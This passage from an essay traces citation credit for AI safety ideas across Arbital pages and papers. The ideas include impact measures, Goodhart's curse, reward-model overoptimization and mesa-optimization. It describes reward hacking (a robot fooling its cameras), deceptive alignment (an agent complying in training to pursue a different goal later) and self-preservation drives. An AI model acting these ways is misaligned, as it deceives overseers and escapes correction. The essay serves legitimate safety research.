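The paper was meant to change how people discussed these problems. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. This is a fair description of discussion about an AI that covers the universe in smiley faces, but it is less fair to Arbital as a whole. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, had listed problems in March of that year, including a safe measure of impact. He suggested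 that researchers look for examples in current machine learning, build toy models, or analyse the problems mathematically. The two groups disagreed about a good deal but asked for some of the same work.

At least one of the paper's authors, Christiano, knew this list. He left several comments on it, one of which quotes a sentence that the page no longer contains. The page was last updated on 14 April 2016, so he almost certainly wrote that comment before then, at least two months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. In another comment, he wrote that he would like a human to reject plans with "huge side effects" and the agent to learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work on problems such as impact directly, while Christiano hoped to turn nearly all of them into ordinary learning problems first.

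This shows only familiarity with the pages. "Side effects" is an everyday phrase, and Christiano was one of six authors. He also had another source for reward hacking. In the same comments, he recalled a conversation with the researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to put a block in a slot. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. Christiano believed that the team fixed this by also giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. Engineers can discover the problem this way without reading about it on a wiki, so an independent origin is quite plausible for reward hacking.

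Later writers have generally had a convenient paper to cite. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes undesired side effects, "reward gaming" and the cleaning robot example from Amodei and colleagues. It accurately cites them as a source for that example and that grouping of problems, and it doesn't claim that they had the ideas first, which would be wrong.

None of these resemblances is enough to show that *Concrete Problems* or the later side-effects papers should have cited Arbital.

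### Turning impact into a number

The laboratory papers added most to the work on side effects. They replaced the imagined AI that cures cancer with small simulated worlds in which researchers can run an agent and observe its behavior. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of such environments, includes a task in which the agent must get from one place to another without changing the world irreversibly. An agent rewarded only for arriving has no reason to avoid irreversible changes. The test is tiny compared with the wiki's examples, but researchers can use it to check whether one proposed measure of side effects works better than another.

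Researchers then needed a measure. Krakovna's approach starts from whether an agent can still get back to a given state of the world. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the reachability of a state *s* from the present state *s̃* is

*R*(*s̃*; *s*) = max E[*γ*^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to reach *s*, *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the agent's possible policies. With *γ* = 0.9, a state that the agent can reliably restore in two steps has a reachability of 0.81. If it has smashed a vase and can never restore the earlier state, *N* is infinite and the reachability is 0. As *γ* approaches 1, the speed of the return stops mattering, and the measure becomes the best available probability of ever getting back.

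In the real world, nothing ever returns to exactly the same state. A strict measure would give every action the same bad result, which is the wiki's problem of the penalty that no longer distinguishes between plans. A more general definition in the paper deals with this by giving partial credit for similar states:

*R*(*s̃*; *s*) = max Σ (1 − *γ*)*γ*^*t* E[e^(−*δ*)],

where the sum runs over the time steps *t*, and *δ* is the distance between *s* and the state the agent has reached at time *t*. An identical state counts as 1, and one at a distance of 0.1 counts as about 0.9. The paper proves that this reduces to the simpler formula if the distance is zero for identical states and infinite for all others. But somebody still has to choose the distance. A replacement vase may be a very close match physically and a poor one to the person who inherited the original, so human values can come back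 in through *δ*.

The words "stepwise relative" in the title mean that the penalty depends on how much less reachable states have become than if the agent had done nothing at that step. The choice of comparison affects whether the agent has a reason to offset its earlier effects. If the comparison is always with a world in which the AI never acted, an AI that has cured cancer has a reason to undo the effect on the death rate. If the comparison is with doing nothing from now on, the cure is already part of the starting point, and killing people would count as a new disruption.

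Alexander Turner proposed measuring impact by the change in an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, an approach called attainable utility preservation. Suppose an agent could get 8 points on some other goal if it did nothing now. An action that would reduce this to 3 has an impact of 5 on that goal, and one that would raise it to 12, perhaps by seizing extra resources, has an impact of 4. The penalty counts both, so it discourages gaining power as well as breaking things. The approach also addresses the problem of the thumb and the distant atoms, because moving a few atoms on the other side of the galaxy hardly alters what anyone can achieve and so adds little to the penalty.

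Neither Krakovna's measure nor Turner's appears in the four Arbital pages. The pages' writers assumed that a suitable measure of distance between outcomes existed and asked what would go wrong if an AI minimized it. Krakovna and Turner had to specify how to calculate one, and they deserve credit for that whether or not they cite Arbital. Arbital deserves credit for cataloguing the failures earlier. A paper that took its account of offsetting or of the weather-controlling AI from that catalogue should cite it, but a paper that found the same failures by running agents in a simulated world need not.

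## Goodhart's curse and the papers on overoptimization since 2018

Goodhart's curse gives a statistical reason to expect the kind of problem Yudkowsky called edge instantiation, even if the goal is right on average. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a proxy *U* that people hoped would match their true values, *V*. He argues that a powerful agent optimizing *U* "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". This happens even though the agent is only looking for very high values of *U*, because those values are unusually common where *U* overestimates *V*.

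### Two ideas under one name

Goodhart's law usually involves people reacting to a target. In one of Arbital's examples, a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, defined in a particular way. Accountants then adjust the balance sheets to meet the definition, and the regulator can no longer infer much from the figure about whether a bank is stable.

The optimizer's curse is that the highest estimate is probably too high, even if the method of estimating is unbiased and no one reacts to the estimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it under this name in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. A similar thing happens at auctions. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, the winner is probably someone who bid too much.

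Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Measuring each option adds an independent error from the same distribution, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten standard normal values averages 1.54, so the best measured score averages about 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. True values and errors vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the chosen option's true value averages about 1.09.

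| Number of options | Best measured score | True value of that option | Highest true value among the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The disappointment grows with the number of options, but so does the true value of the chosen option. This is a numerical version of Garrabrant's counterexample. Someone who knew how large the errors were could halve every score and stop being disappointed, but would still choose the same option.

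The curse does serious damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. In another example on Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, and someone who chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about 90% of the time.

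Smith and Winkler proposed starting from a prior, an expectation of how good the options are likely to be, and distrusting very high estimates accordingly. Yudkowsky objects that this assumes the prior and the noise estimates are correct. If either contains a large mistake, a wide enough search will find options that look good because of it.

He raises the same objection to an AI that treats its goal as an estimate. The programmers give it a formal target, *T*, which they hope captures *V*, and the AI's current estimate of *T* is *U*. As the AI learns, *U* gets closer to *T*, but nothing brings *T* closer to *V*. This resembles the argument about fully updated deference, but here he emphasizes the AI's search, which will tend to find any region where the AI is confident and *T* is wrong.

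Programmers could make the AI extremely cautious about anything uncertain, but it might then never act, and they would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe. The AI's search for a high score would then turn up mistakes in the definition of "safe". Yudkowsky suggests a more direct approach, "mild optimization", in which the AI doesn't push so hard for a high score, but he expects an imperfect version to have loopholes too.

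### A paper that cites the page

Gordon Seidoh Worley, who had used "Goodhart's curse" in the title of a LessWrong post, also cited the page in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2019). The paper advises researchers to choose assumptions that make them less likely to trust a method that doesn't work. Worley uses Goodhart's curse to argue that they should therefore assume a future general AI has a mind. Assuming that it has none looks safer at first, because methods that deal only with an AI's algorithm and behaviour would work either way. But he argues that such methods select for the appearance of alignment, so they will reliably produce AI that departs from human values.

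Worley's paraphrase is stronger than the original. He writes that optimizing for a measure "will implicitly maximize divergence of the measure from the target value", but an optimizer maximizes the score, and a large upward error is only one way to get a high score. If option A scores 10 and is worth 9, while option B scores 6 and is worth 0, an optimizer chooses A, although the divergence is six times larger for B.

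Worley also claims that optimizing a measure "however weakly" makes failure more likely. Yudkowsky's claim is about powerful agents. He expects the problem to get worse as they become more powerful, and he leaves the exact conditions for it open. The Arbital page is a good source for the name and the general idea, but it doesn't support the word "reliably", which Worley's conclusion depends on.

The reference is accurate but incomplete. The text cites "Yudkowsky, 2017a", and the entry in the reference list gives Yudkowsky's name, the page's title, the year 2017 and an access date of 3 July 2018, but doesn't name Arbital or give a URL. Worley gives no URLs for the other entries either, but a reader can find a journal article without one much more easily than a page on an unnamed website.

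Worley traces the optimizer's curse to a 1984 article by J. Richard Harrison and James March on disappointment after decisions, published 22 years before Smith and Winkler's paper. He cites Smith and Winkler for the explanation of the bias. The Arbital page mentions only "the proposers of the Optimizer's Curse", so Worley credits this half of Goodhart's curse better than his source does.

Worley also quotes Goodhart's original sentence in the same words as Manheim and Garrabrant, as do at least two later papers. Arbital therefore probably misquoted it, unless the others all copied the same mistake.

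### The four types

Worley adds that the curse is "also known as 'regressional Goodharting'", a term he takes from Manheim and Garrabrant. They distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also selects for noise. The best-of-ten example is a pure case.
- **Extremal:** optimization leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. An instrument may measure wind speed accurately until the wind exceeds what it was designed for.
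- **Causal:** somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the connection. A teacher who changes pupils' test scores raises the measure without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In the familiar and possibly untrue story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Yudkowsky's page covers much of the same ground without separating it in this way. His account of the optimizer's curse describes regressional effects, his examples of the accountants and the programmers paid by the line are adversarial, and his example of the microscopic smiley faces is extremal. The page has very little on causal effects. Worley's definition, which equates Goodhart's curse with regressional effects, is therefore too narrow. Regressional effects are also the type that Yudkowsky was least sure the curse covered, since Garrabrant's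 counterexample is purely regressional.

The page probably predates the taxonomy. Worley dates the page to 2017, and the earliest version of the taxonomy is a LessWrong post that Garrabrant published on 30 December 2017. If Worley's year is right, the post came first only if Yudkowsky created the page in the last two days of the year.

The fourth version of the paper, from February 2019, doesn't cite the page. Manheim and Garrabrant list seven works: Goodhart's original paper, Garrabrant's post, a comparison of Goodhart with the social scientist Donald Campbell, Campbell's article on the corruption of social indicators, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a German book on the cobra effect, and Gregory Lewis's 2014 LessWrong post "Why the tails come apart". They cite Lewis for the regressional type and don't cite Smith and Winkler or Yudkowsky. Two of the seven works are forum posts, so they were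 willing to cite informal writing.

Garrabrant must have known about at least some of this work on Arbital, since he gave a MIRI email address in the paper and Yudkowsky credits him by name on the page for the counterexample. In the stored text of LessWrong's import of that page, his name is missing and the credit reads "Observation due to 111".

In 2019 Garrabrant also co-wrote a survey of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its reference list includes six Arbital pages, each with Yudkowsky's name, a year, a title, the site's name and an address. The addresses use aliases, which could change, but the entries are otherwise close to ideal. In its discussion of Goodhart's law, the survey cites the page *Complexity of Value* ("Yudkowsky 2015a") for the statement that we don't know what we want.

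"Goodhart's Curse" is not among the six. The survey cites Smith and Winkler for the optimizer's curse and Manheim and Garrabrant for the four types. For the claim that optimization amplifies small differences between what we say we want and what we really want, it cites "Optimization Amplifies", a 2018 forum post by Garrabrant. Yudkowsky had made almost the same claim on Arbital, apparently a year earlier. Of the works on Goodhart's law discussed here, the survey comes closest to leaving out a credit it owed. But it cites other Arbital pages, so it can't have left this one out because it was on Arbital.

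### Overoptimization in the laboratory

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, so optimizing too hard for high rewards can make the answers worse. Measuring this properly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

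They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen, much as in the example with ten options. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

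The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as its square root, the gold scores were approximately

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* describes the initial gain and *β* how quickly it turns into a loss. If *α* were 0.8 and *β* were 0.2, for example, the gold score under best-of-*n* would be 0.6 at *d* = 1, peak at 0.8 when *d* = 2, and return to 0 at *d* = 4. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak would come at about 150 answers.

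Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 answers and then found that it held for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. Using a larger language model did not worsen overoptimization, although they tried only two sizes.

The curves are averages, and the results for individual questions are much less regular. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of ten answers from one model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

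The four types were useful in explaining these results. For normally distributed values and errors, the expected gold score given a proxy score *x* is

E[gold] + (*x* − E[gold] − E[error]) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

The fraction at the end is one half in the best-of-ten example. It is always positive, so noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the formulas might fail for models that were.

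Their explanation is plausible, but they acknowledged that a different kind of noise could also produce the fall. The experiment compares two models with each other, so it doesn't measure any difference between the gold model and what people actually want, which is Yudkowsky's *V*.

The 2022 preprint cites Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant, and the 2015 corrigibility paper, but no Arbital page. It also leaves out Smith and Winkler, although choosing the best of *n* noisy scores is exactly the situation they described. But it too cites informal sources, including blog posts, an Alignment Forum post and a Google Doc.

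### When does the curse apply?

Two later papers address a question Yudkowsky left open, which is when optimizing a proxy does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that optimizing a proxy reliably fails.

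Their explanation is geometric. The agent's possible ways of behaving form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving towards the proxy at first increases the true reward too. Eventually the agent reaches a side and has to turn along it, which may reduce the true reward. If developers know roughly how large the angle is, they can stop optimizing before this happens. Stopping early prevented the fall in every test, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

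El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how common very large errors are. The measure remains useful for a very long time if the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores, so that further optimization is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the overall correlation is 0.9, it may be unwise to select more strictly than the top 49%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

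This weakens the argument that led Gao and colleagues to extremal effects, since independent noise can make the true score fall if its tail is thick enough. It also makes Garrabrant's counterexample look like a special case that depends on the normal distribution. In a related comment under the Arbital page, a reader had pointed out that if the feature you care about is bounded and the noise isn't, the most promising options will be the noisiest. Another commenter reported making progress on the same question with Drake Thomas. The page did prompt people to work on the problem, but citation counts don't include wiki comments.

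### Which source became standard

The table shows what some of the later papers cite. "Unknown" means that the source doesn't appear where the paper discusses earlier work on Goodhart's law, but the paper may cite it elsewhere.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) is mainly about people gaming targets. In one of its examples, English hospitals reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said they were seen that quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returns to the experiments with reward models and examines how the best achievable performance depends on the amount of preference data.

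| Paper | Goodhart | Manheim and Garrabrant | Gao and colleagues | Arbital's "Goodhart's Curse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Uminsky | Yes | Yes | Not yet published | Unknown |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

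The experiments by Gao and colleagues have become a standard reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies their reinforcement learning formula to methods that don't train a separate reward model. The formula fits these methods surprisingly well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fits about equally well.

All five papers in the table cite the 2018 taxonomy, as do Worley and the survey of embedded agency. Only Worley is known to cite the Arbital page too, and he consulted both on the same day. The taxonomy is clearly the usual reference in this group, but it can't be said to have replaced the Arbital page, because there is no sign that the page ever had that role.

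The taxonomy's four types explain part of its advantage over Yudkowsky's Arbital page. Gao and colleagues go through the types one at a time and use them to interpret their two coefficients, and Thomas and Uminsky summarize all four. The Arbital page wouldn't have served either purpose. But Karwowski and colleagues cite the taxonomy only as a later elaboration of Goodhart's law, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites it for the general point that optimizing a metric makes it less useful. The Arbital page would have supported that point equally well, so here the taxonomy probably had the advantage of being a paper with "Goodhart's Law" in the title that other people already cited.

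Readers who don't care about formal publication also tend to be referred to the taxonomy. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on Goodhart's law, last edited in October 2022, recommends Garrabrant's original post and Wikipedia for further reading. Neither is a formal paper, and Wikipedia is a wiki like Arbital, but the page doesn't recommend Arbital.

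## From "optimization daemons" to "mesa-optimizers" in 2019

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes the danger that heavy optimization may produce something with goals of its own, which is different from the danger of optimizing a model for the wrong target that Gao and colleagues studied. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which gave the idea its current name in 2019, cited the page in a footnote that also criticized it and expressed the hope of replacing it.

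### Evolution as the example

Natural selection "optimizes" DNA in that genes that get copied more become more common. This process involves no planning, but in one case it produced brains that can plan. At first, pursuing their goals also led creatures with these brains to reproduce. Then humans began to create and share ideas, and their abilities grew very quickly. They ended up in circumstances where pursuing their goals no longer reliably spread their genes.

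Yudkowsky, whom later researchers name as the page's author, calls an optimizer that arises in this way a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection. His AI example is an advanced system that heavily optimizes one of its own internal parts until a daemon emerges there and takes over. The daemon might end up with a goal nobody chose, such as maximizing something that used to correlate with available computer memory. He also warns that although humans turned out more humane than natural selection, this is no reason to expect the same of whatever emerges from an AI.

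Wherever anyone applies optimization pressure, Arbital recommends making sure that at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and the developers know this.
2. The thing under pressure is too simple to contain one. A three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons is probably safe, however hard anyone optimizes it.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating separate reasoning systems.
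4. Any reasoning systems that the AI does create share all its goals and safety properties, such as obeying the same shutdown button.

The third condition is vulnerable to the nearest unblocked strategy problem if programmers rely on banning particular types of daemon. The fourth resembles the corrigibility paper's requirement about subagents.

The comparison with evolution is older than Arbital. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on the SL4 mailing list why people are not "faithful servants of our genes". Dai answered that genes had two ways of keeping people loyal, and both were failing. One was built-in desires, which people can bypass with birth control. The other was beliefs learned in childhood, such as the belief in a God who wants people to have children. Dai expected a superintelligent AI to get around its builders' constraints just as easily.

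Dai blamed "parasitic memes", ideas that have spread too fast for genes to keep up since the invention of the printing press. The Arbital page also places the break after brains began to share ideas, so the two accounts share more than a metaphor. However, Dai was writing about an AI that escapes constraints its builders deliberately imposed. The message doesn't include the general claim that optimizing a system hard enough can create a new optimizer inside it.

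The Arbital page doesn't mention Dai, but the idea was probably discovered independently. When reposting the message as *my 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for ai*, Dai wrote that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Dai had largely forgotten it too, and thought the idea was new when people discussed it at a MIRI workshop.

### A footnote that cites the page and rejects its term

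*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. A neural network that compares possible plans would be an optimizer. If training produces such a network, the paper calls the training algorithm the "base optimizer" and the network the "mesa-optimizer".

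Hubinger and colleagues cite the Arbital page in a footnote, where they acknowledge that earlier work often centred on "optimization daemons", a framework they consider "potentially misleading" and "hope to supplant". They explain that the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and therefore has "anthropomorphic connotations".

That reason is only partly convincing, because "Risks from Learned Optimization" soon uses humans and evolution to explain its own terms. Evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and a decision not to have children shows that the two can have different objectives. The paper cautions that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. The passage doesn't cite Arbital, although it uses the Arbital page's main example for the same purpose.

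Their objection to the word "daemon" is stronger. Yudkowsky writes of a daemon "erupting" and taking over an AI, which makes it sound like a creature living inside the machine. Hubinger and colleagues devote a paragraph to preventing this misunderstanding. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole neural network, and they mostly think of the base optimizer as a simple algorithm with no intention of creating anything.

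"Risks from Learned Optimization" cites an article by Joe Cheal that had proposed "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The corrigibility paper did not credit Miles for its term in this way. MIRI supported the 2019 research and Garrabrant was one of the five authors, so this was not a rival group renaming somebody else's idea.

### What the 2019 paper added

The base objective is the score that training uses to choose between models, and the mesa-objective is what the resulting model searches for. Programmers specify the first but not the second. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *π_θ* for its behaviour, training looks for the *θ* that maximizes

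E[*O_base*(*π_θ*)], where *π_θ* is the behaviour *π* that maximizes E[*O_mesa*(*π* | *θ*)].

The mesa-objective affects the score only through the model's behaviour, so two models with different goals will score the same if they behave the same way in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The tiny smiley faces are a failure of outer alignment. Arbital's daemons are failures of inner alignment, but the Arbital page doesn't draw this distinction or name the two problems.

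The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets 1 point for reaching a door. An agent whose objective is to reach doors will score 1 in every maze, but so will an agent whose objective is to reach red things, and more training on the same mazes won't distinguish between them. In a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, an agent that goes to a blue door is "robustly aligned", while one that goes just as skilfully to a red object is "pseudo-aligned". The agent might also wander aimlessly, which would be an ordinary failure to generalize. Pseudo-alignment worries safety researchers more because the agent is still competent.

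Yudkowsky gives heavy optimization pressure as the cause of daemons. Hubinger and colleagues add a simple model of when training would favour a mesa-optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend and has to prepare the model for *N* different situations. A model that can contribute *x* bits of its own search in each situation costs *f*(*x*) bits to find, so the total for each situation is

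(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For instance, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and a searching model uses 250 of them but contributes 5 bits in each situation. With one situation, ready-made rules give 1,000 bits and the searching model gives 750 + 5 = 755. With 100 situations, the rules give 10 bits in each and the searching model gives 7.5 + 5 = 12.5. The calculation is crude, as they say, but it explains why a varied environment would favour search. It also suggests training each system on a narrow range of tasks, a precaution missing from Arbital's list.

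The largest addition is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to keep a different goal. In the paper's example, a robot can go to corner A or corner B in each of five rounds. Its programmers want it to go to A, but its own goal is B. The first two rounds are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the programmers will change its goal to A, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in the last three.

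Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must care about what happens after its parameters change, it must know roughly what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Arbital's page has nothing comparable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already described the general fear of an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough not to. Hubinger and colleagues cite the book for its "treacherous turn" and connect the idea to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type of Goodhart's law. They call their work speculative and do not think the machine learning systems of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers.

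The last two conditions on Arbital's page are about an intelligent AI that builds other reasoning systems, perhaps on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues mostly set this case aside in their paper, so researchers who study it have a reason to cite Arbital even if they prefer the newer vocabulary.

### An entry without a year

The paper's bibliography has 35 entries, including one for Arbital. On MIRI's page for the paper, that entry reads "Eliezer Yudkowsky. Optimization daemons." The PDF adds the page's address, which uses the alias "daemons", though the permanent id would have been safer. The entry credits a person rather than an institution, which is better than the credit given to other pages in some informal sources, but it leaves out the year, the access date and, except in the address, the site name.

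The missing year stands out because other informal writing in the same list has one. Yudkowsky's blog post "Measuring optimization power" is dated 2008, four online pieces by Christiano are dated between 2016 and 2019, and Daniel Filan's post about bottle caps is dated 2018. The only other entry without a year is Cheal's article on "mesa", which does have a volume number.

This is probably because blog posts display a fixed date, while an Arbital page may have had several. But the survey of embedded agency includes dated entries for Arbital pages, so the problem was solvable.

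The omission makes it harder to see who was first, because the bibliography doesn't show whether the page is from 2010 or 2019, and the mirror's copy of the text has no byline. LessWrong dates the page "probably in 2016". An older entry on the forum's wiki, *Optimization daemons*, lends some support to that date by listing two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. The term was therefore in use at least two years before the paper, and the footnote presents it as earlier work, so the order isn't in serious doubt even though the reference doesn't establish it.

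Christiano also used the old term in his posts. In a 2018 post listed in the bibliography, he asked whether minimal circuits are "daemon-free". In another, "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", he used the words "unlucky empirical situation" as a bare link to the Arbital page, according to LessWrong.

### Whom later papers credit

Two papers from 2025 cite only the 2019 paper when they introduce its ideas. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites it for "inner misalignment", and the survey *AI Deception* cites it for mesa-optimization. Both citations are accurate, since the 2019 paper introduced those terms and the Arbital page contains neither.

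Other researchers use a newer term, *goal misgeneralization*, for a system that stays capable in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal there. The agent that goes to red objects is an example. The term applies whether or not the agent is searching internally, so researchers can test for it by watching behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

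They prove that ordinary training can allow an agent to ignore the cheese if few training mazes place it outside the corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and training stops once the agent is within 2% of the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1%, so it can meet that standard. To prevent this, they have an adversary choose the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The adversary keeps moving the cheese until the agent gains nothing by ignoring it. In their experiments, methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed.

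Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran something close to the red-door test. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some of them on two different objects in turn, then had them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, which suggests that a similar agent in the 2019 example might favour doors over red things. The agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of the objects predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents trained on two objects often kept their first goal after the second stage of training.

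The table shows whom four papers credit where they introduce an idea. None credits Arbital there, though any of them may cite it elsewhere.

| Paper | Idea | Work credited |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Inner misalignment | Hubinger and colleagues |
| *AI Deception* | Mesa-optimization | Hubinger and colleagues |
| *AI Deception* | Deceptive alignment | Carlsmith; Ngo and colleagues |
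| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Christiano; Langosco and colleagues; Shah and colleagues |
| Brown and Young | Goal misgeneralization | Langosco and colleagues; Shah and colleagues |

Brown and Young do cite "Hubinger et al., 2021", but to support the general need to predict how AI systems will behave. This is probably the 2019 paper cited under a later date. If so, formal papers can also be cited under different dates.

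The 2019 paper has begun to lose credit to later work too. It introduced the term "deceptive alignment", but *AI Deception* credits the idea to two works from 2022. The evolution example often appears without a source. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites a single reference for its inner alignment vocabulary, then calls humans a "famous example" and retells the story with contraception and a taste for sweet food, without attributing it to anyone.

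### A new name or a fuller account?

Even the wiki on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own forum, calls the 2019 paper the "primary reference work" for mesa-optimization. The revision history of the wiki's *mesa optimization* entry shows that editors converted it from the old entry on daemons. They changed the description of humans from "optimization daemons of natural selection" to mesa-optimizers of natural selection. They kept the older names and a short history that includes both Dai and the Arbital page.

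The Arbital page arguably lost credit when the term changed. Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the old term and largely succeeded, so a search for "mesa-optimizer" won't find a page that uses only "daemon". They also cited the page only once, in a footnote that left out the year, and reused its main example without citing it again. Anyone who knows the idea only from the 2025 papers would reasonably assume that it began in 2019.

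The other reading is that *Risks from Learned Optimization* gave the credit once, and later researchers cited that paper because it was the fuller account. This fits most of the evidence better. Researchers who write about inner alignment, pseudo-alignment or deceptive alignment need a source that defines those terms, and the Arbital page does not. Those who follow the 2019 paper's footnote will find Yudkowsky's name and the page's title. Credit later shifted from the 2019 paper to other sources in the same way, even though that paper was never on a wiki.

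The basic claim that optimizing one system can produce another optimizer with different goals appeared on Arbital first, with humans as the example. A paper can correctly cite Hubinger and colleagues for the term "mesa-optimizer", but it gets the history wrong if it credits them with originating the claim.

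## Papers on AI risk since 2020: instrumental convergence, orthogonality and pivotal acts

Papers on instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis already existed when Arbital opened, whereas optimization daemons had no dedicated paper until 2019. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro described this tendency in a 2008 conference paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and Nick Bostrom named it in a 2012 article, "The Superintelligent Will". In the same article, Bostrom set out the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

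Yudkowsky explained the term *pivotal act* on Arbital. It means an action that makes a large and lasting difference for the better, such as using the first very powerful AI to stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

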